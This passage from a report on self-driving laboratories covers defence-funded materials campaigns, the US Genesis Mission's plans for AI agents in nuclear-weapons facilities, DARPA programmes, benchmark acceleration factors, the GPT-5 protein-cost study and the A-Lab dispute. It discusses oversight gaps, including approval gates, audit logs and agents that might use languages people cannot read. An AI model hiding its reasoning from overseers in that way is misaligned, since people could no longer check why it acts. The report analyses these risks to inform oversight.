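Other teams have run closed-loop experiments on thin films. The US Navy and Air Force research offices and NIST funded the study reported in *Real-time experiment-theory closed-loop interaction for autonomous materials science* (2024). The study aimed to produce a phase diagram, a map of the solid and liquid forms that a mixture takes at each composition and temperature. People first made films in which the proportions of tin and bismuth changed gradually across the surface. The system then heated the films and used X-rays to find where one form changed into another. After each measurement, it updated a thermodynamic model of the whole diagram and used the new prediction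 to decide where to measure next.

Maruyama and colleagues report that the campaign took a sixth of the experiments otherwise needed and ran without human intervention. Tin–bismuth is a good test of the method because it is a familiar solder system and researchers can check the answer, but the campaign is weaker evidence of how well the method would work on a mixture whose thermodynamics nobody has modelled.

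### Crushing 25,000 plastic shells

The largest campaign with a military connection, at Boston University, studied structures that absorb energy when crushed. *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership* (Snapp, Verdier and colleagues, 2024) has a co-author from the US Army's Soldier Center, which develops protective equipment. The centre also funded follow-up design work, published as *Data-Driven Nonlinear Deformation Design of 3D-Printable Shells* (Silverman, Snapp and colleagues, 2024).

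A good protective structure absorbs a lot of energy without passing on a force that would damage whatever is behind it. The team measured this with an efficiency, K:

K = (1/σₜ) ∫ σ dε, from ε = 0 to εₜ

σ is the stress on the part (force per unit area) and ε is the strain, the fraction by which the part has shortened. The threshold σₜ is the greatest stress the protected object can withstand, and εₜ is the strain at which the part first exceeds it. A part that held the threshold stress until it had lost 80% of its height, and then stiffened, would score 80%. Real parts score less because the stress dips as their walls buckle.

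Five 3D printers made the parts, which were hollow shells defined by 11 geometric variables and printed in one of seven plastics. A robot arm took each shell to a scale, a camera and a press, and Bayesian optimisation selected the next design. The system typically completed about 50 experiments a day and ran for about 60% of the campaign. It performed 25,387 experiments, of which 13,250 gave valid data. The rest helped to show which shapes the printers could not make.

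The efficiency did not climb steadily. Snapp and colleagues observe that the large jumps usually followed either a lucky choice by the software or a change that people made, and they single out three such changes:

| Experiment | What people noticed | What they changed | Best efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,829 | Scoring every part at one fixed threshold hid the reasons for a low score | Recorded each part's best efficiency and the threshold at which it occurred | Rose from 45% to 55% |
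| 15,678 | Many stiff plastic parts had the right mass but the wrong height | Cooled the parts before the robot removed them, because it had been bending them while warm | Rose from 60% to 68% |
| 17,730 | The surrogate model kept underestimating the best parts | Fitted the model only to data close to the best result | Rose from 70.6% to 75.2% |

The second change dealt with an equipment fault that better planning could not have fixed. The quality checks were rejecting the damaged parts, but a person had to connect the pattern of rejections with a hot printing surface.

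The top score, 75.2%, beat the previous record of 71.8%, held by balsa wood. But it was the highest of thousands of noisy readings, and further copies of the same design averaged 73.1%. Another design averaged 73.3% over 15 copies, so the fairer margin over balsa is about 1.5 percentage points rather than 3.4. That is still remarkable for a cheap plastic, because printed structures had typically scored below 50%.

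Boston University's *A Self-Driving Lab* reports that the US military is interested in using the results for helmet padding, but the designs are not yet ready for that use. The record-breaking plastic stays crushed at about 23% of its original height, so padding made from it would protect the wearer only once. The best design in a rubbery plastic recovered about 99% of its height within a minute, but its energy-absorption efficiency averaged only 53%. The press also squeezed the parts slowly, whereas a helmet must absorb sudden blows.

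### Alloys for armour and other extreme conditions

The US Army has a programme, High-Throughput Materials Discovery for Extreme Environments (HTMDEC), to find materials that can withstand high-speed impacts, extreme heat and rapid acceleration. Texas A&M University (2023) describes the first phase as a contest of ideas among about a dozen university and Army teams, each looking for much faster ways to find such materials. Texas A&M leads one team, BIRDSHOT, and has since completed two alloy campaigns.

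*A BRAVE Alloy Design Campaign (Bayesian Risk-aware Alloy discovery and Exploration)* (Mulukutla, Khatamsaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second. The team considered mixtures of up to eight metals. Varying the proportions in steps of 4% gave about 3.4 million compositions, and thermodynamic software predicted that about 27,000 of them would form the single crystal structure the team wanted. The team made 48 alloys in three batches. It chose the first 16 for variety, so experimental results could guide only the later batches.

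Each alloy had five scores, including strength, how far it stretched and how deeply a projectile would penetrate it. The penetration depth came from a simulation calibrated with measurements on the alloy, so nobody had to fire a projectile at a plate. Each ingot weighed about 35 grams, far too little to make a plate.

Failed experiments were a serious problem. When an alloy formed a second, brittle structure, the team counted it as a failure and got no usable data from it on the five goals. The software therefore learned to lower the scores of candidates that were likely to fail. A planner can use a similar method for safety.

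Vanadium made the alloys stronger but also encouraged the brittle structure. The three strongest alloys contained 24% vanadium, and so did three of the failures. Mulukutla and colleagues did not want a hard limit, and they argue that one would have ruled out this whole region of compositions. This is plausible, but they did not run a second campaign with a hard limit for comparison.

In this loop, software chose each batch from the previous results, but the work between batches was conventional metallurgy. Each ingot had to be turned over and remelted ten times, then heated for a day before testing. The campaign was closer to the piecewise arrangement, in which people carry out or connect the steps, than to ARES.

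At an Army-funded laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, described in *AIMD-L* (Hufnagel, Addepalli and colleagues, 2026), a conveyor and six robot arms move metal samples between instruments. At one station, a laser launches aluminium discs 1.5 mm across at a thin sample at up to about 2,000 metres per second, while another laser measures how the back of the sample moves. The station can do thousands of these tests a day, each at about a thousandth of the cost of a test with a conventional gas or powder gun, which can do only a handful a day.

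Early data show the value of measuring a metal's response to impact directly. As the team added titanium to copper, ordinary hardness kept increasing, but the stress at which the metal began to deform permanently under shock peaked at about 3% titanium and then fell. An optimiser set to maximise hardness, which is easier to measure, would have moved away from the alloy that best resisted this deformation.

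An AI agent can already direct this laboratory and use its results to decide what to measure next. But Hufnagel and colleagues state that the laboratory cannot carry out fully automated closed-loop optimisation, because it cannot yet make new alloys or change the internal structure of the ones it has. Adding rolling or forging would be hard because the noise, vibration, heat and dirt would interfere with the lasers and other precision instruments. The researchers think processing and measurement will probably need separate rooms, perhaps with robots carrying samples between them.

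The defence-related projects therefore differ greatly in how much of the work the loop includes:

| Project | Experiments | Steps inside the loop | Steps outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARES, first planner | More than 600 | Choosing conditions, growing nanotubes, measuring growth | Making chips; setting the target rate |
| ARES, Bayesian optimisation | 209 in two campaigns, plus 73 to start them | The same | Making chips; setting the goal and limits |
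| Tin–bismuth films | A sixth of the usual number | Heating, measuring, updating the theory | Making the films |
| Plastic shells | 25,387 | Design, printing, weighing, crushing | Confirming failures; revising the method |
| BIRDSHOT alloys, second campaign | 48 alloys | Choosing later batches from results | Melting, heat treatment |
| Johns Hopkins laboratory | Thousands of tests a day | Measurement, with an AI agent able to choose what to test | Making and processing samples |

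Closing the loop was easiest where one machine could both make and measure the sample, as in ARES. Structural metals are harder because their strength depends on how they are melted, rolled and heated, which is slow and difficult to automate. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *An Accelerated Paradigm for Developing Mission-Critical Materials* (2025) describes another effort to apply AI and robotics to metal parts for the defence industry, but presents it as a method under development.

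### Energetic materials and other gaps

None of these projects made or tested an energetic material. Claims about AI in explosives research need care because they may refer to computer screening, automated handling or a true closed loop. Screening predicts the properties of candidate molecules without anyone having to make them. Automated handling keeps people at a distance, but they still make every decision. Neither shows that a laboratory has closed the loop. The Livermore experiment with a dropped vial, for example, was about handling, and a person steered the robot arm.

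Materials that absorb radar and other electromagnetic waves are used in stealth coatings and electronic shielding. Research on them shows a similar gap between design and experiment, with well-advanced design software but largely undeveloped self-driving laboratories. The review *Machine Learning-Empowered Electromagnetic Wave Absorbing Materials* divides the research into eight steps, from reading the literature to revising the hypothesis, and finds that AI is used in only two of them, to replace slow simulations and to optimise designs.

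There also appears to be no public account of a completed defence campaign on medical countermeasures or protective filters that gives the number of experiments, the division of labour and the result, as the ARES and Boston papers do. The same appears to be true of campaigns run by defence laboratories in the United Kingdom, China and Australia, or by NATO's research bodies.

Chinese researchers work on the same materials. Li, Wang and colleagues describe Carbon Copilot, a platform that combines machine learning and automation to grow carbon nanotubes. It recommended a titanium–platinum catalyst that outperformed the usual iron ones, and it let the team accurately control how densely the tubes grew. They present the work as a contribution to materials science. It shows that researchers in China have the relevant skills, but it is not evidence of a military programme.

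### What secrecy does to the evidence

The public cases are a biased sample of what defence laboratories have done. Most come from American universities or the Air Force's unclassified research, where scientists are free to publish and have good reason to. Weapons work is much less likely to appear. Campaigns that found nothing useful are probably missing too, since even civilian researchers seldom publish them.

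Classified work is not necessarily more advanced than published work. Classified laboratories may have more money and more urgent problems, but they also have to do without many commercial tools and outside collaborators. It is unclear from the published cases which effect is stronger. Those cases show that closed loops work for several kinds of unclassified materials research, and that people had to intervene repeatedly during the largest campaign.

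Even the published work can be hard to recognise as defence research. The tin–bismuth study reads as ordinary materials science, and its military funding appears in one line of the acknowledgements. A count of defence studies based on titles or laboratory names would leave it out.

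## What are governments building now, and who objects?

Most of the published defence campaigns used a single laboratory and one kind of sample. Through the Genesis Mission, the US government now wants to connect robots, supercomputers and AI agents across its national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. The programme is largely civilian, but it includes plans for AI to help run weapons experiments.

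### The executive order

President Donald Trump launched the mission on 24 November 2025 by signing the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025). In it he compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department runs 17 national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, so it is responsible for both the civilian science and the weapons work.

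The department's main task is to build a shared platform that combines its supercomputers and scientific data with AI models, agents that plan research, and tools for automated experiments and manufacturing. The order gives the energy secretary a series of deadlines, including these:

- Within 60 days, list at least 20 scientific challenges for the mission.
- Within 240 days (by 22 July 2026), review the robotic laboratories and production facilities that AI could direct, and the technical and operational standards they need.
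- Within 270 days (by 21 August 2026), try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge.
- Within a year, and every year after that, report to the president on progress.

The 240-day review could show how many federal laboratories can run a closed loop and which standards they lack. The Department of Energy does not appear to have published it, and the order does not require publication. On the day the review was due, the department announced nearly 300 projects, the mission's first, in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

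The order covers security in some detail, including classification, supply chains, cybersecurity and user vetting. It contains no comparable instructions on laboratory safety, although existing safety law still applies and the standards in the review might cover it.

According to Dille's *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (2026), Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, said in December 2026 that the department was already deploying agents across its laboratories and working towards a broader network. His statement would also cover agents that write code or search papers, so it does not show how many laboratories are self-driving. Carnegie Mellon University has a project to connect self-driving laboratories. The university's *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement* names Argonne, a civilian laboratory, and Lawrence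 Livermore, a weapons laboratory, as partners.

### The nuclear challenges

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* set out 26 challenges in February 2026. One is to build AI-driven autonomous laboratories for science in general, and the department lists two early efforts towards it. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, software called BacterAI chooses experiments on the limits of microbial growth, and automated equipment runs them in a closed loop. The other effort, at Argonne, is an AI platform for simulating and designing combustion systems, and the department's description doesn't mention a robotic laboratory.

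Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven challenges that focus on nuclear weapons and national security. An eighth, on materials for "strategic deterrence", belongs with them because it also relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the nuclear stockpile. Three of the eight cover detecting and responding to nuclear threats, tracing radioactive material to its source, and spotting signs that a country or group is seeking a bomb. A fourth would turn old test records into searchable data. The other four would change how the NNSA runs experiments, makes materials and weapons, or checks that the work is safe.

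The materials challenge comes closest to a self-driving laboratory. Simulations would screen candidate materials, robotic laboratories would test them, and the results would improve the simulations. Software would then assemble the evidence for qualification, which means showing that a material or part made by a given process reliably meets its requirements.

The same challenge includes agents that would invent and test methods of purifying plutonium and pass only the best to scientists for review. The Department of Energy expects this to reduce months of work to days, but it cites no trial to support this. Scientists who saw only the best methods would be unlikely to notice if a faulty measurement had made the software reject a good one.

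### A "facility operating system" for weapons experiments

Another challenge concerns the facilities where the NNSA studies how weapons behave. At one Los Alamos site, according to Scientific American, giant X-ray machines film mock weapon materials as they implode. There are few such facilities, and the department blames slow design, paperwork and analysis for a backlog of experiments.

As a remedy, the department proposes an AI "facility operating system", in which agents would plan and schedule experiments and steer them in real time. The agents would also combine live measurements with simulations to get as much information as possible from each test. The department hopes this will reduce the number of expensive physical tests.

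The plan includes approval gates, where the system must wait for an authorised person before it continues, and audit logs, which record every action the system takes. The department treats both as work still to be done, along with digital twins of the facilities and common standards for provenance records.

The published plan does not specify which decisions would need approval, who would give it or what that person would see. Some decisions would also have to be made too quickly for a person to approve them. An implosion lasts a tiny fraction of a second, so a person can approve the set-up beforehand and the next test afterwards, but cannot approve decisions during the implosion itself. Any adjustments during the test would have to stay within limits people had set in advance.

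Another challenge, on "removing red tape", would use language models to read the safety requirements for hazardous facilities, draft safety analyses and produce work plans. The department aims to cut planning and documentation time by more than half. It describes the current policies as "mostly well-intended" but no longer compatible with the urgency of weapons production.

The department promises expert oversight and a full record of every analysis. Faster paperwork could improve safety if it gave engineers more time to look for hazards. But if similar models planned an experiment and drafted its hazard analysis, the same mistake could appear in both, and a reviewer with half the time might miss it.

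### Four testbeds for laboratory robots

The Department of Energy's civilian Office of Science is paying for more basic work on laboratory robots. *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026) describes the four projects the office selected in October 2026. None of the lead laboratories designs nuclear weapons, but the department expects the projects to produce open software, robot skills and safety practices that others can reuse.

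| Testbed | Lead laboratory | Purpose | What it must develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Argonne | Robots that improve with experience | A central robotics test area and several trial sites; reusable robot skills; safety mechanisms |
| DART | Brookhaven | Finding out when robotic autonomy is reliable and scientifically valid | "Adversarial" digital models for stress tests; a verified failure atlas; ways to transfer skills between different robots |
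| TRACE | Oak Ridge | Connecting equipment and reproducing results across laboratories | Standard interfaces; formal descriptions of what each device can do; complete provenance records; tests that others can rerun |
| SPIRE | SLAC | Autonomy at large X-ray and electron facilities | Links between sample-handling robots, detectors and accelerator controls, for decisions that take from microseconds to hours |

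DART is the most directly useful of the four for judging whether a laboratory can be trusted. Its failure atlas would presumably list confirmed ways in which laboratory robots go wrong, although the department has not described its contents. Such a list could help remedy the shortage of failed runs in agents' training that *LabRobFail* identified. DART will also check both whether the robot completed its movement and whether the experiment came out right. In the dye test described earlier, the robot made the planned transfers but the dilutions were wrong, so only a check of the experiment's result would have caught the problem.

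The Department of Energy's original call for proposals, *Robotics and Automation Testbeds for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), suggests measures that include time to a result, reproducibility, task success rate and average time between human interventions, but not the accident rate. Applicants could build equipment that imitates radiological, chemical or mechanical hazards and use it to test interlocks, but this was one of six topics they could choose from.

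The average time between interventions is a useful measure of a robot's reliability, but it overstates reliability when operators fail to notice that the robot needs help.

The budget is small by the mission's standards. The department planned to spend $30 million over three years on two or three awards of $3 million to $5 million a year each. Only $2 million was available in the 2026 financial year, and the rest depends on future decisions by Congress. Four awards at $3 million a year would cost $36 million over three years, so either the budget has grown or the awards are smaller than planned.

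### DARPA's plans

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. Its recent work on autonomous science ranges from a questionnaire to a project in a working laboratory.

The questionnaire is a request for information on autonomous biology, numbered DARPA-SN-26-96, which the agency issued on 23 June 2026 with replies due by 22 July. Apadula and Levin, in *DARPA Autonomous Science for Biological Applications RFI*, summarise it for a consultancy that advises companies on federal funding. DARPA asked about five subjects:

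- the current state of the technology
- the obstacles to sharing methods between laboratories
- the most valuable applications
- safety and security
- how people and agents can work together

The safety questions in DARPA's request cover the risks of running self-driving laboratories, existing safeguards, and whether simulation or formal verification (mathematical proof that software obeys its rules) could help. The request is market research and does not commit DARPA to anything. Apadula and Levin write that the field is still looking for applications in which autonomous science has a unique advantage over conventional methods, which is a more cautious view than the one in the Genesis documents.

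DARPA has also offered money for theory through *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication* (MATHBAC, 2026), a call for research on how groups of AI agents make discoveries. The call starts from the premise that AI is better at searching among possible solutions than at forming new hypotheses. It paraphrases chemists who wrote that software can find new molecules and reactions but could not have found the periodic table.

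The programme is due to last 34 months. In the first phase, which lasts 16 months and pays up to $2 million per award, some teams will study how agents should exchange messages, and others how agents can extract general laws from data. One example in the call is to give a model data from many acid–base reactions and see whether it can separate what they have in common from the details of each experiment. In the second phase, agents would adapt themselves to become better at discovery. According to the call, DARPA does not intend the programme to produce applications or specific products, so the programme itself will not build a laboratory.

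MATHBAC could nonetheless affect how well people can supervise a self-driving laboratory. Agents in the first phase will communicate in ordinary language and numbers, but DARPA expects the second phase to explore new languages for particular subjects. If agents planned experiments in a language that people could not read, the provenance record might contain every message and still not show why the system ran an experiment. DARPA's *MATHBAC* page does say that agents should evolve "in an explainable way", and an independent team will check the programme's results.

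Medra, a San Francisco company, says a DARPA-funded project is helping it turn scientific goals and written protocols into experiments that machines can run, measure and improve. The company opened its laboratory in April 2026 and uses it for work on antibodies, proteins, gene editing and cells.

Medra's announcement does not give the contract's value or any results, and DARPA does not appear to have published its own account. Core Memory's *A Hundred Robots Are Running A Bio Lab*, an outside report on the site, describes about a hundred robot arms and five customers with experiments scheduled. It also warns that companies have been overpromising laboratory automation for two decades.

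DARPA's other efforts are smaller or more specialised. In 2024 the agency set aside $4.5 million for up to 45 projects on AI and biology, with autonomous science as one of five topics (DARPA, 2024). Through *UC-RAPID*, a funding topic for small businesses, it seeks a closed-loop system for growing cells from many animal species.

### Awards, plans and other countries

Announcements about these programmes often mix money that agencies have awarded with money they hope to spend. The main public figures are:

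| Programme | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis platform and related research | $320 million | Awarded, December 2025; includes 14 projects on robotics and automated laboratories |
| Genesis challenge teams | $294 million | Offered; first projects selected in July 2026 |
| Genesis second-phase projects | $159 million | Awarded to 12 projects, October 2026; may overlap with the row above |
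| Four robotics testbeds | $30 million | Planned; $2 million available in the first year |
| National Science Foundation cloud laboratories | $380 million | Awarded to 20 teams over four years |
| MATHBAC, first phase | Up to $2 million per award | Offered; applications closed in June 2026 |
| DARPA request on autonomous biology | None | Information only |

The first figure comes from insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) and the third from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the department's new name for AI in science. Many Genesis awards have little to do with robotic laboratories. One of the 12 second-phase projects performs calculations in particle physics, and another, also called MAESTRO, is about geothermal energy.

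The mission's headline budget is much larger, at $5 billion, with contributions from several federal agencies, according to *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026). But much of the money is not new. Most of the Department of Energy's funding comes from its regular annual budget and includes work that its Office of Science was already supporting, according to IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

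The largest award specifically for automated laboratories is civilian. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is paying for a network that researchers across the United States will be able to program remotely. A charity, the Astera Institute, is adding about $20 million and will help the teams publish their data quickly. Classified laboratories could still adopt the network's equipment and software.

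Other governments are also investing. In 2023 Canada awarded about C$200 million to the University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium, which develops self-driving laboratories for materials and medicines. DARPA's MATHBAC call mentions a partnership between the British government and Google DeepMind. Both are civilian programmes, so they are little evidence of what foreign defence ministries are planning.

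### The dispute over speed

Supporters of these programmes argue that better materials are essential to military strength and that experiments limit how quickly they can be developed. The Department of Energy describes new alloys, polymers and composites as "vital to defense and industry" and looks forward to doing years of materials research in a fraction of the time. NNSA (2025) is more direct, listing "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" among its aims for the mission. Medra's founder, Michelle Lee, makes a similar case for biology, arguing that AI models can now propose molecules and hypotheses so readily that the bottleneck is shifting to the experiments that check them.

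Gil has urged people working on the mission to move faster, promising "an urgency that will feel deeply uncomfortable", according to training slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026).

Finding a material is only the first step, which weakens this argument. The Department of Energy itself says that getting from discovery to market usually takes many years to decades, and hopes to reduce this to between months and a few years. Suppose a new alloy takes two years to find and eight more to qualify and put into production. If a self-driving laboratory made the search 100 times faster, the whole process would still take just over eight years.

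Qualification also requires repeating the same test many times, which an optimiser avoids to save time. For example, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 parts will fail, an engineer relying on testing alone would have to test 299 parts without a failure. Robots can do much of this testing faster, but they cannot speed up a test of how a material ages over ten years.

The department recognises the problem, which is why its materials challenge also covers production and qualification. Sensors would detect faults as a factory made a part, and the department expects this to greatly reduce the need for qualification tests. This could save far more time than a faster search. It is also riskier, because engineers would rely on sensors and models instead of some of the tests that might reveal a mistake. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, warned in Scientific American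 against treating AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth". He was mainly discussing the assessment of nuclear attacks, but the warning applies equally to a model that predicts whether a part will work.

Critics also worry about what faster research might discover. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who once worked at Lawrence Livermore, told Scientific American that much of the science in the Genesis Mission is dual-use. He gave the example of synthetic biology research that reveals how to make a biological weapon. He also fears that hackers could steal the results, and he suggests spending some of the mission's resources on countermeasures and cybersecurity.

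Slow qualification protects much less against these dangers than against a sudden new generation of military equipment. An air force needs thousands of reliable parts and years of evidence that they are safe. A terrorist group or a hostile state that stole a dangerous result might accept a product that often failed or harmed the people who made it. It would still need materials, equipment and skill to make a weapon, but it could skip much of the work that takes a responsible user years.

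The third objection is that the public knows little about the weapons work. Scientific American reports that most public descriptions of the mission emphasise science, and that neither the department nor the two weapons laboratories it contacted answered its questions. Lin is less alarmed by the use of AI in weapons research itself, which he considers the next step in a long history of computing. He says nobody in the US government is proposing to let AI decide whether to launch a nuclear attack.

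The slow pace of production gives Congress time to question a new weapon before it enters service. That time is useful only if legislators know about the work, and the NNSA wants to shorten it by delivering new weapons in "a fraction of the traditional time and cost". Weapon designs have to stay classified, but the department could publish a version of its review of robotic laboratories, whose public release is overdue. That version could include the number of laboratories and their safety standards without revealing how any weapon works.

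## Are the results faster, and can they be trusted?

When developers say that a self-driving laboratory speeds up research, they may mean one of three things. It may run more experiments a day, which depends mostly on the machinery. It may need fewer experiments to reach a target, which depends mostly on the planner. Or it may reach a correct and useful result sooner, which also depends on how well it measures and checks its samples. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. For example, the hundredfold rise in daily output at ARES came from its machinery, not its planner.

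### Counting experiments

Daily output is easy to overstate. The Boston University system that crushed plastic shells typically completed about 50 experiments a day. If that figure covers only the days when the system was running, downtime and invalid data reduced it to about 16 valid results per calendar day.

The usual measure of the planner's contribution is the acceleration factor, the number of experiments a baseline method needs to reach a target divided by the number the system needs. Suppose a team wants a coating of a certain hardness. If choosing conditions at random takes 120 experiments and the planner takes 20, the acceleration factor is 6. Suppose also that a person can run 2 experiments a day and robots can run 20.

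| Who or what chooses | Who or what runs them | Experiments needed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Person | 120 | 60 |
| Random choice | Robots | 120 | 6 |
| Experienced chemist | Person | 30 | 15 |
| Experienced chemist | Robots | 30 | 1.5 |
| Planner | Robots | 20 | 1 |

The team could truthfully announce that its laboratory was 60 times faster than choosing experiments at random and running them by hand, but few chemists choose experiments at random. The acceleration factor falls from 6 to 1.5, and the overall gain from 60 to 15, when the comparison is with an experienced chemist who needs 30 experiments. Most of the remaining gain comes from the robots, which would speed up the chemist's work just as much.

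The acceleration factor also depends on the target. Random sampling has a 50% chance of finding a result in the top 1% within 69 experiments, because the chance of missing every time is 0.99^69, or about 0.5. For the top 0.1%, it needs 693 experiments. If a planner reaches the first target in 20 experiments and the second in 30, its acceleration factor is about 3.5 for the first target and 23 for the second. A team that chooses its target after seeing the results can therefore choose the one that gives the higher factor.

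### What the benchmarks found

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), partly funded by the US Army Research Office, reviewed the published measurements. It found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, of which only about 40% tried to measure the benefit. The reported acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

Most of these factors come from easy comparisons. Of the 33 that Adesiji and colleagues list, 19 use random sampling as the baseline, and only 7 come from studies that ran both the planner's campaign and the baseline campaign as physical experiments. The others replay old data or use a simulation. Replaying data saves the cost of new experiments but limits the planner to experiments that somebody has already done. The factor of 100 came from a simulated search for palladium films, in which the planner needed 100 steps to match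 what random sampling achieved in 10,000. A factor below 1 would mean that the planner did worse than the baseline, and none of the 33 is that low. That may be because no planner in these studies did worse, but teams are also less likely to publish such a result.

In one set of experiments on tough 3D-printed structures, the acceleration factor depended heavily on the target. It was 18 when the target was the best result from a fixed grid of designs, and 56 when the target was the best result the planner found within a time limit.

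Comparisons with people are rare and show smaller gains. In a simulation with one variable, synthesis temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimisation needed 10. A harder test compared the optimiser with 50 expert chemists on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimiser was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions in the data, which none of the chemists did. Expert knowledge thus helped most at the start, but the optimiser made better use of the results as they accumulated.

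Adesiji and colleagues also compared the planner's best result with random sampling's after the same number of experiments. The planner's advantage usually peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrank, because random sampling eventually covers most of the possibilities too. For the four variables in the ARES nanotube campaigns, the peak would come at 40 to 80 experiments. In their simulations, noisy measurements greatly delayed the peak when good results occupied a small part of the range, so a better instrument may save more time than a better planner.

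The median 6-fold speed-up from choosing experiments well is far below the 100-fold to 1,000-fold speed-up that Abolhasani projects for a national network. The two figures are not directly comparable, because his covers the whole time to a solution and includes faster equipment. Even so, most of his projected gain would have to come from other sources.

### GPT-5 and 36,000 protein recipes

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) reported a 40% fall in the cost of making a protein. Smith, Wong and colleagues give the full account in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The method makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed mixtures to make a standard fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible, and the laboratory used Ginkgo's robots to test about 36,000 of them in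 six months. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

Smith and colleagues took the $698 from another team's published figures and do not report running that team's recipe on their own equipment. They used the same unit prices, so the costs are comparable. But Ginkgo prepared its own cell extract and improved it halfway through the project, and a better extract could explain part of the gain.

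By their figures, a litre of the winning mixture cost about $1,280, against $1,676 for the published recipe. Roughly four-fifths of the saving came from using less cell extract and DNA. Ginkgo's standard protocol fixed the amounts of both, so GPT-5's contribution was to find cheaper mixtures of the other ingredients that yielded more protein with less extract.

The largest improvement came in the fourth round, just after people had changed the DNA and improved the extract. In that round, they also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper containing the $698 recipe. Smith and colleagues did not test these changes separately or run a second campaign with a different planner. The project therefore demonstrates high output and a good recipe but provides no acceleration factor for GPT-5.

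Smith and colleagues write that human work in the laboratory was mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials. Outside the loop, Ginkgo's staff also wrote every instrument protocol, made the cell extract, bought the extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested and repaired faults in the process. They tested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests.

### Everyday faults

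The Ginkgo project also shows what can go wrong when a laboratory runs at high volume. In the first round, copies of the same mixture on one plate could vary by more than 40%. GPT-5 pointed out the problem in its notes, and people responded by diluting some stock solutions so that the dispenser could measure them accurately, and changing others that were forming solid particles. The typical variation then fell to 17%.

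Heavy use of the laboratory made reaction times inconsistent. The reactions were meant to run for 20 hours, but at busy times some plates waited up to 30. Others ran for only 6 hours, with shaking, because a different incubator was free. GPT-5 did not receive the actual times until the fourth round, so its earlier analyses could have attributed differences caused by these scheduling changes to the ingredients.

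Few of the faults came from GPT-5's designs. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two of 480 plates. One, apparently the one with the negative water volume, contained too much liquid. In the other, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so every well received only two sugars and produced no protein. This error rate of less than 1% covers only designs that had passed an automatic check. The team generated about twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail that check.

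### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known argument about whether to trust a self-driving laboratory concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. The targets came from computer predictions of stable crystals.

The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, software calculates the pattern a proposed structure would produce, then adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Different structures can produce nearly the same pattern, so a close match does not prove that the proposed structure is correct.

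Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections on social media soon after publication. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a full critique, published as Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They examined 36 samples that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the product. They found at least one serious problem in 35 of them:

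| Problem | Samples affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Match with the X-ray pattern too poor to rely on | 18 |
| Team had fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common problem was that the prediction software considered only ordered crystals. In an ordered crystal of magnesium and nickel, for example, the two metals occupy separate places in a regular pattern, while in a disordered version any of those places may hold either metal. The software could therefore list an ordered crystal as new even if chemists had known the disordered version for decades. According to Leeman and colleagues, about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. Five were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. The critics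 concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had replied to Palgrave's first objections in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he supplied more data to support the original identifications and accepted that a person could do a "higher-quality refinement". He wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do unaided.

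In 2026, *Nature* published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, who had reanalysed the patterns by hand and had their work checked by reviewers. They confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and judged the other 4 inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The corrected total of 36 compounds from 57 targets includes some partly disordered versions of the targets.

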